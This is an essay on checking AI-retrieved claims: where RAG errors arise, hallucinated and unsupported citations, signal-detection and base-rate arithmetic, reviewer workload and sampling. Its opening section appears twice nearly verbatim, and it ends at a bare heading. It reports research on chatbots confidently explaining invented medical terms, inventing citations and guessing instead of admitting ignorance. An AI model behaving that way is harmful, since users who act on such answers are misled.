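# Checking AI-retrieved information when machines work faster than human reviewers

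## What has to be checked, and where errors enter

An AI search assistant is a program that searches the web or a collection of documents and answers a question in prose, usually with links to its sources. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, are probably the most widely seen example. Chatbots with web search work similarly. "Deep research" agents run many searches in a row and write a long report with citations. All of them use a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. AI-retrieved information is any statement, figure or document that these systems find in outside sources and pass on.

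A traditional search engine gives its user a ranked list, and the user decides which pages to open and which to trust. An AI Overview does most of that work for the user. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put the number of people who see these summaries at 2.5 billion a month and note that they rarely compare a summary with its sources. A reviewer (a person who makes that comparison) or a checker (a program that does) has to go through the summary claim by claim, where a claim is one statement that can be checked by itself. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, or about 13 per overview.

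### From question to cited answer

Most assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages and gives them to the model with the question, so that the model can draw on them as well as its training. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built such a system on a pattern common in industry and sorted its errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them. Errors at an early stage tend to cause errors at later stages. They deliberately left out sources that are themselves wrong or planted, which a reviewer still has to check for.

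Agnoli and colleagues asked Google whether a parent should call a doctor after a child has bumped her head. The final result in this example is real, but the intermediate steps are illustrative because Google does not publish what its software does at each step.

The assistant begins by turning the question into one or more searches. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) lists the ways this goes wrong: the search names the wrong thing, includes an unsupported assumption, or is too vague. If the parent had asked how long to keep the child awake, the search would have been based on the assumption that sleep is dangerous. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traces 9.0% of its own system's errors to the step that splits a question into parts, often because the system did not challenge a false premise. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a clearer case, in which researchers gave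 chatbots fictional patient histories, each with one invented medical term. The chatbots repeated the term and often explained it confidently. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced these errors sharply.

Next, the software retrieves the passages most similar to the query from documents it has already cut into short pieces. If a cut separates the answer from its context, the retriever can miss it. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The answer was that the country faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form, but the passage containing it said only "the country" and never named the Philippines. The retriever therefore scored it low, and the system gave a vague reply about location, climate and topography. In the parent's case, the same error could occur if a list of danger signs were cut off from its heading, "Call a doctor if".

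A selection step then reorders the passages and forwards only the top few to the model. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, a system was asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. It had found the passage with the eight-year sentence but ranked it below the cut-off, so it named the defendant who got four years. Outsiders also cannot see the rules AI Overviews uses to select sources. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

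This ranking doesn't establish that a page is honest. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania in early 2024 and posted two blog posts and two preprints about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting the condition as real. The hoax may have reached them through training data rather than a live search, but a search that returned the same preprints would have posed the same problem.

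After the system chooses passages, the model writes its summary and can misread good material. One AI Overview in the data of Xu and colleagues described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. The model can also give a false answer when the sources don't contain the information. Leung and colleagues asked a system how much a company had raised in December 2018, which was not in their documents, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing.

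Last, the software attaches citations. Google's overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that instruction. Other citations are fabricated, meaning that the cited work does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a simple test for fabricated web addresses. If a link fails and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has no copy from any date, the address is counted as invented. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is merely stale. By this test, 3–13% of the addresses from ten models, mostly of the 2025 generation, were invented, though the test would also count a dead link to a real page as invented if the archive had never saved that page.

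A citation error is harder to notice when the cited work is real but does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked citations to biomedical papers whose index numbers led to a record, and found that 15.9% of those records did not support the claim (10.6% according to a second judging model). The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed support that appeared only in the body of a paper.

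### Four questions about one citation

Suppose an assistant states that 14,000 vehicles a day cross the bridge at Merrow, an imaginary town, and links to a county traffic survey. A reviewer opens the link and finds the survey, so the source exists. The survey gives 14,000, so it supports the claim. The reviewer then asks county officials about the survey, and they have never heard of it. Someone copied the county's letterhead and made up the counts, so the document is not authentic. The officials send the county's real count, which is also 14,000, so the claim is true.

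Small changes to the story give other combinations.

| What happened | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it authentic? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forger's figure happens to be right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The real survey gives 14,000, the assistant writes 41,000 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The county's own counting equipment was faulty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
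| The model invents the survey but gives the right figure | No | No | Does not arise | Yes |

Each question calls for a different check. Opening a link mostly settles whether a source exists. A source supports a claim when it contains what the claim asserts, so somebody has to compare the two. Authenticity depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. A signed record attached to a file (Content Credentials), a hidden signal from the generator (a watermark) or a telephone call to the supposed author can supply part of that record. Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the citation.

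The answers also differ in practice. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 proprietary models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Someone who confirms only that a link works and the page is on topic has therefore not checked whether the page supports the claim. The study calls the 39–77% figure "factual accuracy", but the judging model compared each claim only with the cited page, so the figure measures support, not truth.

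An answer can also be correct while some of its claims are unsupported. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% of 1,609 AI Overviews answered a factual quiz question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and supported in every claim. I would not read too much into the size of that gap.

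## What has to be checked, and where errors enter

An AI search assistant is a program that searches the web or a store of documents and answers a question in prose, usually with links to its sources. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, are probably the most widely seen example. Chatbots with web search work similarly, and "deep research" agents run many searches in a row and write a long report with citations. All of them rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it. AI-retrieved information is anything these systems find in outside sources and pass on, whether a statement, a figure or a document.

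A traditional search engine gives its user a ranked list, and the user decides which pages to open and trust. An AI Overview does most of that work for the user. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put Google's audience for these summaries at 2.5 billion people a month and note that users rarely compare a summary with its sources. A human reviewer or a checker, which is a program that does the same job, has to make that comparison one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement that can be checked by itself. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, or about 13 per overview.

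### From question to cited answer

Most assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages and gives them to the model with the question, so that the model doesn't have to answer from its training alone. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on a common industry pattern and sorts its errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them. Errors at an early stage tend to cause later ones. The list leaves out sources that are wrong or planted, which reviewers still have to check for.

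Agnoli and colleagues asked Google a question a parent might ask, whether to call a doctor after a child bumps their head. Google does not publish what its software does at each step, so the steps described here between the question and the result are illustrative, but the result is real.

The assistant begins by turning the question into one or more searches. According to *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a search can name the wrong thing, build in an unsupported assumption, or be too vague. If the parent had asked how long to keep the child awake, the search would have included the assumption that sleep is dangerous. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traces 9.0% of its own system's errors to the step that splits a question into parts, often because the system did not challenge a false premise. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a related test of chatbots' answers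 rather than their searches. Researchers wrote fictional patient histories, each with one invented medical term, and the chatbots often confidently explained the term. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt made this much less common.

The software then retrieves the short passages, cut earlier from longer documents, that are most similar to the query. A bad cut can hide the answer by separating it from the words that identify its subject. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer (the Philippines faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form) used "the country" instead of the name, so the retriever scored it low, and the system gave a vague reply about location, climate and topography. In the parent's case, the equivalent would be separating a list of danger signs from its heading, "Call a doctor if".

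A selection step then reorders the passages and sends only the top few to the model. In another test, Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The system had found the passage with the eight-year sentence but ranked it below the cut-off, so it named the defendant who got four years. AI Overviews also selects sources by rules that outsiders cannot see. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains it cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

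This ranking doesn't establish that a page is honest. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and, from early 2024, published two blog posts and two preprints about it. They gave the lead author a name that translates as "lying loser", thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and stated outright in at least one of the papers that it was made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real. They may have picked up the hoax from training data rather than a live search, but a search that returned the preprints would have posed the same problem.

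After the passages are chosen, the model writes its summary and can misread good sources. One AI Overview collected by Xu and colleagues described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to a page it cited, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Gaps in the sources can also cause errors. Leung and colleagues asked a system how much a company had raised in December 2018. Their documents didn't contain the answer, but the system replied that the company had raised nothing.

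Last, the software attaches citations. None of the pages cited in Google's overview contained its instruction to the parent to keep the child awake. Other citations have links that fail, either because the page has been removed or because the reference is fabricated, meaning that the cited work does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a simple test to distinguish the two. If a link fails and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has no copy from any date, the address is counted as invented. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. By this test, 3–13% of the addresses from ten models, mostly of the 2025 generation, were invented, though the test would also count a real page as invented if it was never archived.

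A real source cited for a claim it doesn't support is harder to notice than an invented one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations of biomedical papers whose index numbers led to a record, and found that 15.9% of those records did not support the claim (10.6% according to a second judging model). The main judging model read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed support in the rest of a paper.

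### Four questions about one citation

Suppose an assistant states that 14,000 vehicles a day cross the bridge at Merrow, an imaginary town, and links to a county traffic survey. A reviewer opens the link and finds the survey, so the source exists. The survey gives 14,000, so it supports the claim. But the county's staff have never heard of it. Someone used the county's letterhead and made up the counts, so the document is not authentic. The county then sends its real count, which also happens to be 14,000, so the claim is true.

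Small changes to the story give other combinations.

| What happened | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it authentic? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forger's figure happens to be right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The real survey gives 14,000, the assistant writes 41,000 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The county's own counting equipment was faulty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
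| The model invents the survey but gives the right figure | No | No | Does not arise | Yes |

Opening a link is usually enough to check whether a source exists. The source supports a claim if it contains what the claim asserts, so someone has to compare the two. Authenticity depends on provenance, the record of where data came from and what anyone has done to it since. A signed record attached to a file (Content Credentials), a hidden signal from the generator (a watermark), or a phone call to the supposed author can provide part of this record. Checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from outside the citation.

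In practice, a citation can lead to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 proprietary models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reviewer who checks only that the link works and the page is on topic hasn't checked whether it supports the claim. The study calls the 39–77% figure "factual accuracy", but it measures support, because the judging model compared each claim only with the cited page.

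Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 AI Overviews answered a factual quiz question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and supported in every claim. Part of that gap comes from the method, because Oumi checked only the answer for correctness but also checked the overview's other statements for support. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, looked for that support only in the text fragments that Google's links pointed to. Google has replied that the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Still, Agnoli and colleagues, using a different method and only health questions, found no relation between how accurate an overview was by physicians' criteria and how well its citations supported it.

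### Hallucination, deliberate falsehood and fabricated data

Researchers use "hallucination" both for statements that a source does not support and for statements that are false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input sentence. In work on summaries, it came to cover any passage that the source does not support, even a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods. It is clearer to keep "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods that a model generates, and to call a statement that its source does not support an "unsupported claim".

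Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce such falsehoods. They treat a model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and they test this classifier on an even mix of true statements and random errors. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its misclassification rate on this test, minus some correction terms that are usually small. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate can be estimated from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues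 hold that their analysis also applies to models with search.

Hallucinations are unintended, but someone writes a deliberate falsehood for a purpose, as with the bixonimania preprints. An assistant that repeats such a falsehood accurately will pass any test of whether the source supports its claim. Fabricated data are figures or records presented as measurements that nobody took. They may come from a person or a model, and they complicate the question of authenticity because a paper can be the genuine work of its named author and still contain a table of patients who never existed. A reviewer then has to trace the origin of both the document and its numbers.

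### What machine speed means

The most obvious part of the problem is volume. In Rao and colleagues' data, one deep research agent gave 113 web addresses per question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* applies the 9% error rate from Oumi's study to more than 5 trillion Google searches a year and estimates that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate assumes that every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues saw one on 13.7% of trending queries, which would lower the estimate to about 7 million an hour. Even the lower figure assumes that everyday searches resemble the hard quiz questions in Oumi's study.

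In an essay on what he calls AI asymmetry, Martin Monperrus argues that review works only when the producer and the evaluator have similar capacity. Otherwise, he argues, reviewers burn out and start to approve whatever arrives. He concludes that programs should check what programs produce. He offers no data, and whether checkers are good enough to do this has to be tested.

Speed also means that programs act on one another's results. In a deep research system, some components search and summarise, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They tested each component's output against its input in three open-source systems. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9–14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component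 that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of those were statements its input did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a dropped link. These percentages are rough, because they come from only 20 research tasks and were based on the judgements of a model that agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

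Users and software often act on retrieved information before anyone has checked it. No editor sees an AI Overview before the user does, and the user may act on it without opening any links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. A research agent chooses its next search based on the last result, before anyone reads its report.

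### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on checking comes mainly from experiments, audits and case reports. In an experiment, the researchers know which items are false, so they can measure exactly how many errors people catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that a model had extracted from three popular-science articles. All 15 original answers were right, so the team had the model write plausible wrong ones and set their share at 30%. However, "correct" meant only that an answer matched the article, and the participants knew that their task was to judge the answers. Audits test real products, but only at one date and with one set of questions. Xu and colleagues found 11.0% of claims unsupported for trending queries in March and April 2026, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated about 43% of cited statements for health questions in September. These figures do not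 show that the product got worse, because the audits used different questions and different rules for support. Case reports show that a harm can happen. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rao and colleagues mention, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Case reports cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counts the briefs in which a lawyer found the invented case before filing.

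## The arithmetic of checking: error rates, base rates and reviewer time

A reviewer can make two kinds of error: passing a false claim or flagging a true one. The hit rate, H, is the share of false claims that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of true claims flagged. Neither rate is enough to judge a reviewer by itself, because someone who flags every claim has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

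### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell false claims from true ones and how readily the reviewer flags claims in general. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener heard a faint tone. Applied to checking, the theory assumes that every claim causes the reviewer some doubt. False claims cause more doubt on average, but some true claims cause more than some false ones. The reviewer flags a claim when the doubt exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

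Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into the point on the normal curve below which that share lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average doubt for false claims and the average doubt for true ones. At a d' of 0, the reviewer cannot tell true claims from false ones. Response bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point halfway between those averages. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag claims and negative when the reviewer flags them readily.

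A reviewer who flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones has a d' of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.38, since z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The d' means the reviewer is fairly good at telling false claims from true ones, and the positive c means the reviewer is somewhat reluctant to flag.

Misinformation researchers use d' to measure discernment, but they often reverse the labels. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, a "hit" is a true statement that someone judges true. The reversal leaves d' unchanged and flips the sign of c.

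Low skill and high reluctance to flag errors need different remedies. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items late in a shift have usually changed their criterion for calling an item faulty, and the remedies developed for that would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff have lost practice and catch only 21.5% of errors when their automatic checker breaks down. If the staff accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% with no added skill (d' is about 0.86 in both cases).

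A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error is more common. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that had to decide when to use a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples.

Both formulas assume that doubt follows a normal curve for true and for false claims, with the same spread in both. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. If the spreads differ, d' changes even when only the criterion has moved. Small tests can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual fix takes half an item off a perfect score, so a reviewer who catches 20 false claims out of 20 gets a hit rate of 19.5/20, or 97.5%.

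### Why most flags can be wrong

The same reviewer now checks 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. The reviewer flags 140 of the 200 false claims and misses 60, and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 true claims. Only 140 of the 1,120 flags, or 12.5%, are correct.

At a base rate of 30%, which Irons and colleagues chose for their experiment, the same reviewer flags 2,100 of the 3,000 false claims and 700 of the 7,000 true ones, so 75% of flags are right. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by H/F, which is 7 here. Odds of 1 to 49 (a 2% base rate) become 1 to 7, and odds of 3 to 7 (a 30% base rate) become 3 to 1.

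At low base rates, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are right much more than catching more errors does. If the reviewer caught all 200 false claims at the same false-alarm rate, 17% of flags would be right. If the hit rate stayed at 70% and the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, 59% would be right.

A reviewer can reduce false alarms without any gain in skill by moving the criterion, but then more falsehoods get through. These are the results for 10,000 claims at a 2% base rate, with d' held at 1.81:

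| Response bias (c) | H | F | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 163 | 37 | 1,796 | 8% |
| 0.38 | 70% | 10% | 140 | 60 | 980 | 12.5% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 3.5% | 100 | 100 | 348 | 22% |

The best row depends on how much harm a missed falsehood does compared with the time reviewers spend on a false alarm, so a hospital and a trivia site should probably choose different rows.

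The same arithmetic applies to programs. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are right. If half are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the calculation to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small site logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if a detector catches all 20, its false-alarm rate must be as low as about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms.

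He also expected faster computers to make this worse, because they would log more harmless activity without attracting more intruders. AI-retrieved information differs because a system that produces ten times as many claims at the same error rate also produces ten times as many false ones. The share of flags that are correct therefore stays the same while the workload grows.

These results surprise people, including those who use such tests at work. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example, in which a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for this figure often give the test's 80% detection rate instead.

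### Rare errors also change the reviewer

So far H and F have stayed fixed while the base rate changed, but in practice people become less likely to report a target when they rarely meet one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises baggage X-ray experiments in which the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were both lower when 2% of bags held a target than when 50% did. A checking experiment with many false items may therefore overstate the share of them a reviewer would catch at work.

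The best evidence on experts comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months. About 1% of cases during that time had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that was not statistically significant.

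By the formulas above, c moved from about −0.28 in the session to 0.16 in the clinic. The calculated d' also fell, from 1.79 to 1.37, but I wouldn't rely on that drop, because the clinic figure pools 14 radiologists who each saw about eight of the cases. The radiologists also knew during the session that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

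The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* describes an experiment in which 1,006 people each judged 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. The base rate had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But the participants didn't know the base rate and got no feedback until the end, so they had little reason to adjust. Four fakes in 20 is also far from rare, and overall accuracy can stay the same while the hit and false alarm rates both change.

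Feedback can shift the criterion back. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert bursts of trials with many targets and tell people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

### Reviewer hours and queues

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 claims an hour and each check takes 33 seconds, a pace taken from an experiment on people checking AI answers. Checking one hour of output would take 330,000 seconds, or about 92 hours. To keep up, the organisation would need about 92 reviewers working without breaks.

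Ninety reviewers can check about 9,818 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by about 182 claims an hour. It reaches about 4,364 after a day and keeps growing as long as claims arrive faster than reviewers finish them. Working through the night reduces the backlog only if the system stops producing claims.

To keep the queue short, review capacity must exceed the average inflow of claims, because claims arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle minutes for busy periods. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and random checking times, the average number of claims waiting or under review is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That average is 9 claims when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and 99 claims at 99%.

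The 33 seconds cover only a first judgement. If investigating each flag properly takes ten minutes, reviewers will need another 187 hours for the 1,120 flags from the earlier example, and will spend 163 of those hours on true claims.

### What a random sample can establish

An organisation that cannot check everything can check a random sample. If a fraction p of claims is false, the chance that n random claims are all true is (1 − p) to the power n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a reviewer checks n random claims and finds no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

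For 300 claims, the bound is 1%, and checking them takes under three hours at 33 seconds each. The size of the whole collection hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, which makes sampling attractive when output grows quickly.

The bound doesn't identify which claims are false. Among 10,000 claims, an error rate just under 1% would leave almost 100 false ones. If exactly one claim is false, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A publisher can use sampling to judge whether a system is good enough to use, but sampling doesn't protect a patient who acts on the one false answer.

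The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the bound rises to 3/(0.7n), or about 1.4% for 300 claims. Even when the reviewer finds no errors in the whole sample, one category may still have a high error rate. If only 20 of the 300 claims were about medicine, the bound for medical claims is about 14%.

### Second checks and copied sources

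A second reviewer can catch some of what the first one missed. How much depends on whether they miss the same things. For two checks that each miss a share p of false claims:

joint miss rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The correlation r is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same claims. If each check misses 20%, together they miss 4% at r = 0, 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1, the same as one check alone.

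Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same claims. Suppose half of the false claims are easy and everyone catches them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 40% of them. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all false claims. Two reviewers both miss a given hard claim 16% of the time, so together they miss 8% of all false claims, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Programs that look things up in the same incomplete database are also prone to miss the same claims.

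The rule for combining the two answers also affects how many false claims are caught and how many flags are right. Two reviewers might each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, with unrelated errors, and check the same 10,000 claims, 200 of them false. If a flag from either reviewer counts, they catch 182 false claims, but only 9% of the flagged claims are false. If both have to flag a claim, half of the flagged claims are false, but they catch only 98. Stanislaw and Todorov recount a compromise from radiology. After research showed that radiologists disagreed partly because their criteria differed, they were instructed to go through all images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

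Majority votes can even increase errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed more. Epping and colleagues attribute this to a bias that the students shared, but voting makes results worse even with unrelated errors when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, if each person has a 48.9% chance of being right, a majority of three has about a 48.4% chance. In nearly all of the less extreme conditions, voting reduced errors.

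Agreement among sources, like agreement among reviewers, is weaker evidence when they are not independent. Suppose a source is four times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false. Three independent sources that make the claim multiply the odds by 64, which raises a 50% probability to 98%. If two of them copied the third, the odds rise only fourfold and the probability reaches 80%, so counting all three overstates the evidence. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes the equivalent mistake in research that uses generative AI, where people count the nominal number of observations when the effective number is much smaller.

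In the Merrow example, three news sites might all report 14,000 vehicles a day because each took the figure from the same forged survey. Their agreement would then show only that they copied it accurately. To count independent sources, a reviewer has to find out where each site got the figure. The same applies when several chatbots agree, as they did about bixonimania, which had a single origin.

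### Must human review collapse?

Monperrus argues against human review because AI produces work faster than people can check it. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." He says a careful reader needs a few hours for one research paper, while an AI drafts fifty in that time.

*NOVA* (2026) shows that when a system must verify every candidate result and verification costs much more than generation, verification limits the rate of discovery. If generating a claim costs one cent and verifying it costs a dollar, making generation free would let a fixed budget cover only 1% more verified claims. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds that when software cannot check whether output is correct, human review grows in proportion to the work.

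But a queue is only bound to grow if nobody can limit the inflow or add reviewers, and if a person has to check every item and spend as long on each as before. People have changed each of these conditions. The open-source project Pi automatically closes code contributions from anyone it doesn't already trust, according to *the final bottleneck*, a developer's essay on review. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while its list of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a reciprocal-reviewing requirement. That rule ties the number of reviewers to the number of submissions, but it didn't cover the area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions. Their load rose from 11.6 submissions each to 14.1. The longer list of reviewers also doesn't show that the reviews were good.

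Checking an answer can take far less work than producing it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes a long search but anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking the rows, columns and boxes. It finds that most deep-search questions are also easier to check than to answer, and that the gap grows as the questions get harder.

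Looking up whether a reference exists is one of the easiest checks. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a program that only looked up each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. The program caught 21.8% of bad references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of good ones. It missed many because a bad reference can carry a real DOI that belongs to another paper. Language models that judged the whole reference caught more, and most took 1–10 seconds per reference. Software can run many such checks at once.

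Kim and colleagues hold that a person still has to review every flag, so the false-alarm rate determines how much labour a checker saves. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of bad references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of good ones. If a system produced 10,000 references an hour and 2% were bad, the checker would flag about 1,761. At 33 seconds per reference, reviewing those flags would take about 16 people, compared with 92 to review everything, though 17 bad references would be missed. GPT-5.1 with access to publication databases caught 96.7% of bad references but flagged 47.8% of good ones. It would need 45 reviewers, nearly three times as many as Claude, and only 4% of its flags would be right.

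These savings apply to checking whether a reference exists and has the right details. The other questions can take reviewers much longer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that a reviewer judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data must first reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and needs the same knowledge as someone choosing the analysis. Better models may not close this gap. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that models learn most from tasks whose answers software can check quickly. If that is right, the remaining errors should increasingly be the ones that take a long time to find.

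The claim that human review must collapse is therefore too strong, but it holds for work where each judgement needs an expert and every item matters. Even there, a growing queue need not stop production. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pressure to automate leads organisations to release unverified output instead of waiting for reviewers.

Handing the checking to programs, as Monperrus recommends, also has a drawback that appears only when the programs fail. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a less informative checker. But staff with the very good checker have less reason to practise, so when it first fails they catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff with the less informative one. These figures come from a numerical illustration, so researchers would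 still have to measure how quickly real reviewers lose the skill.

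## Experiments on people judging content without help

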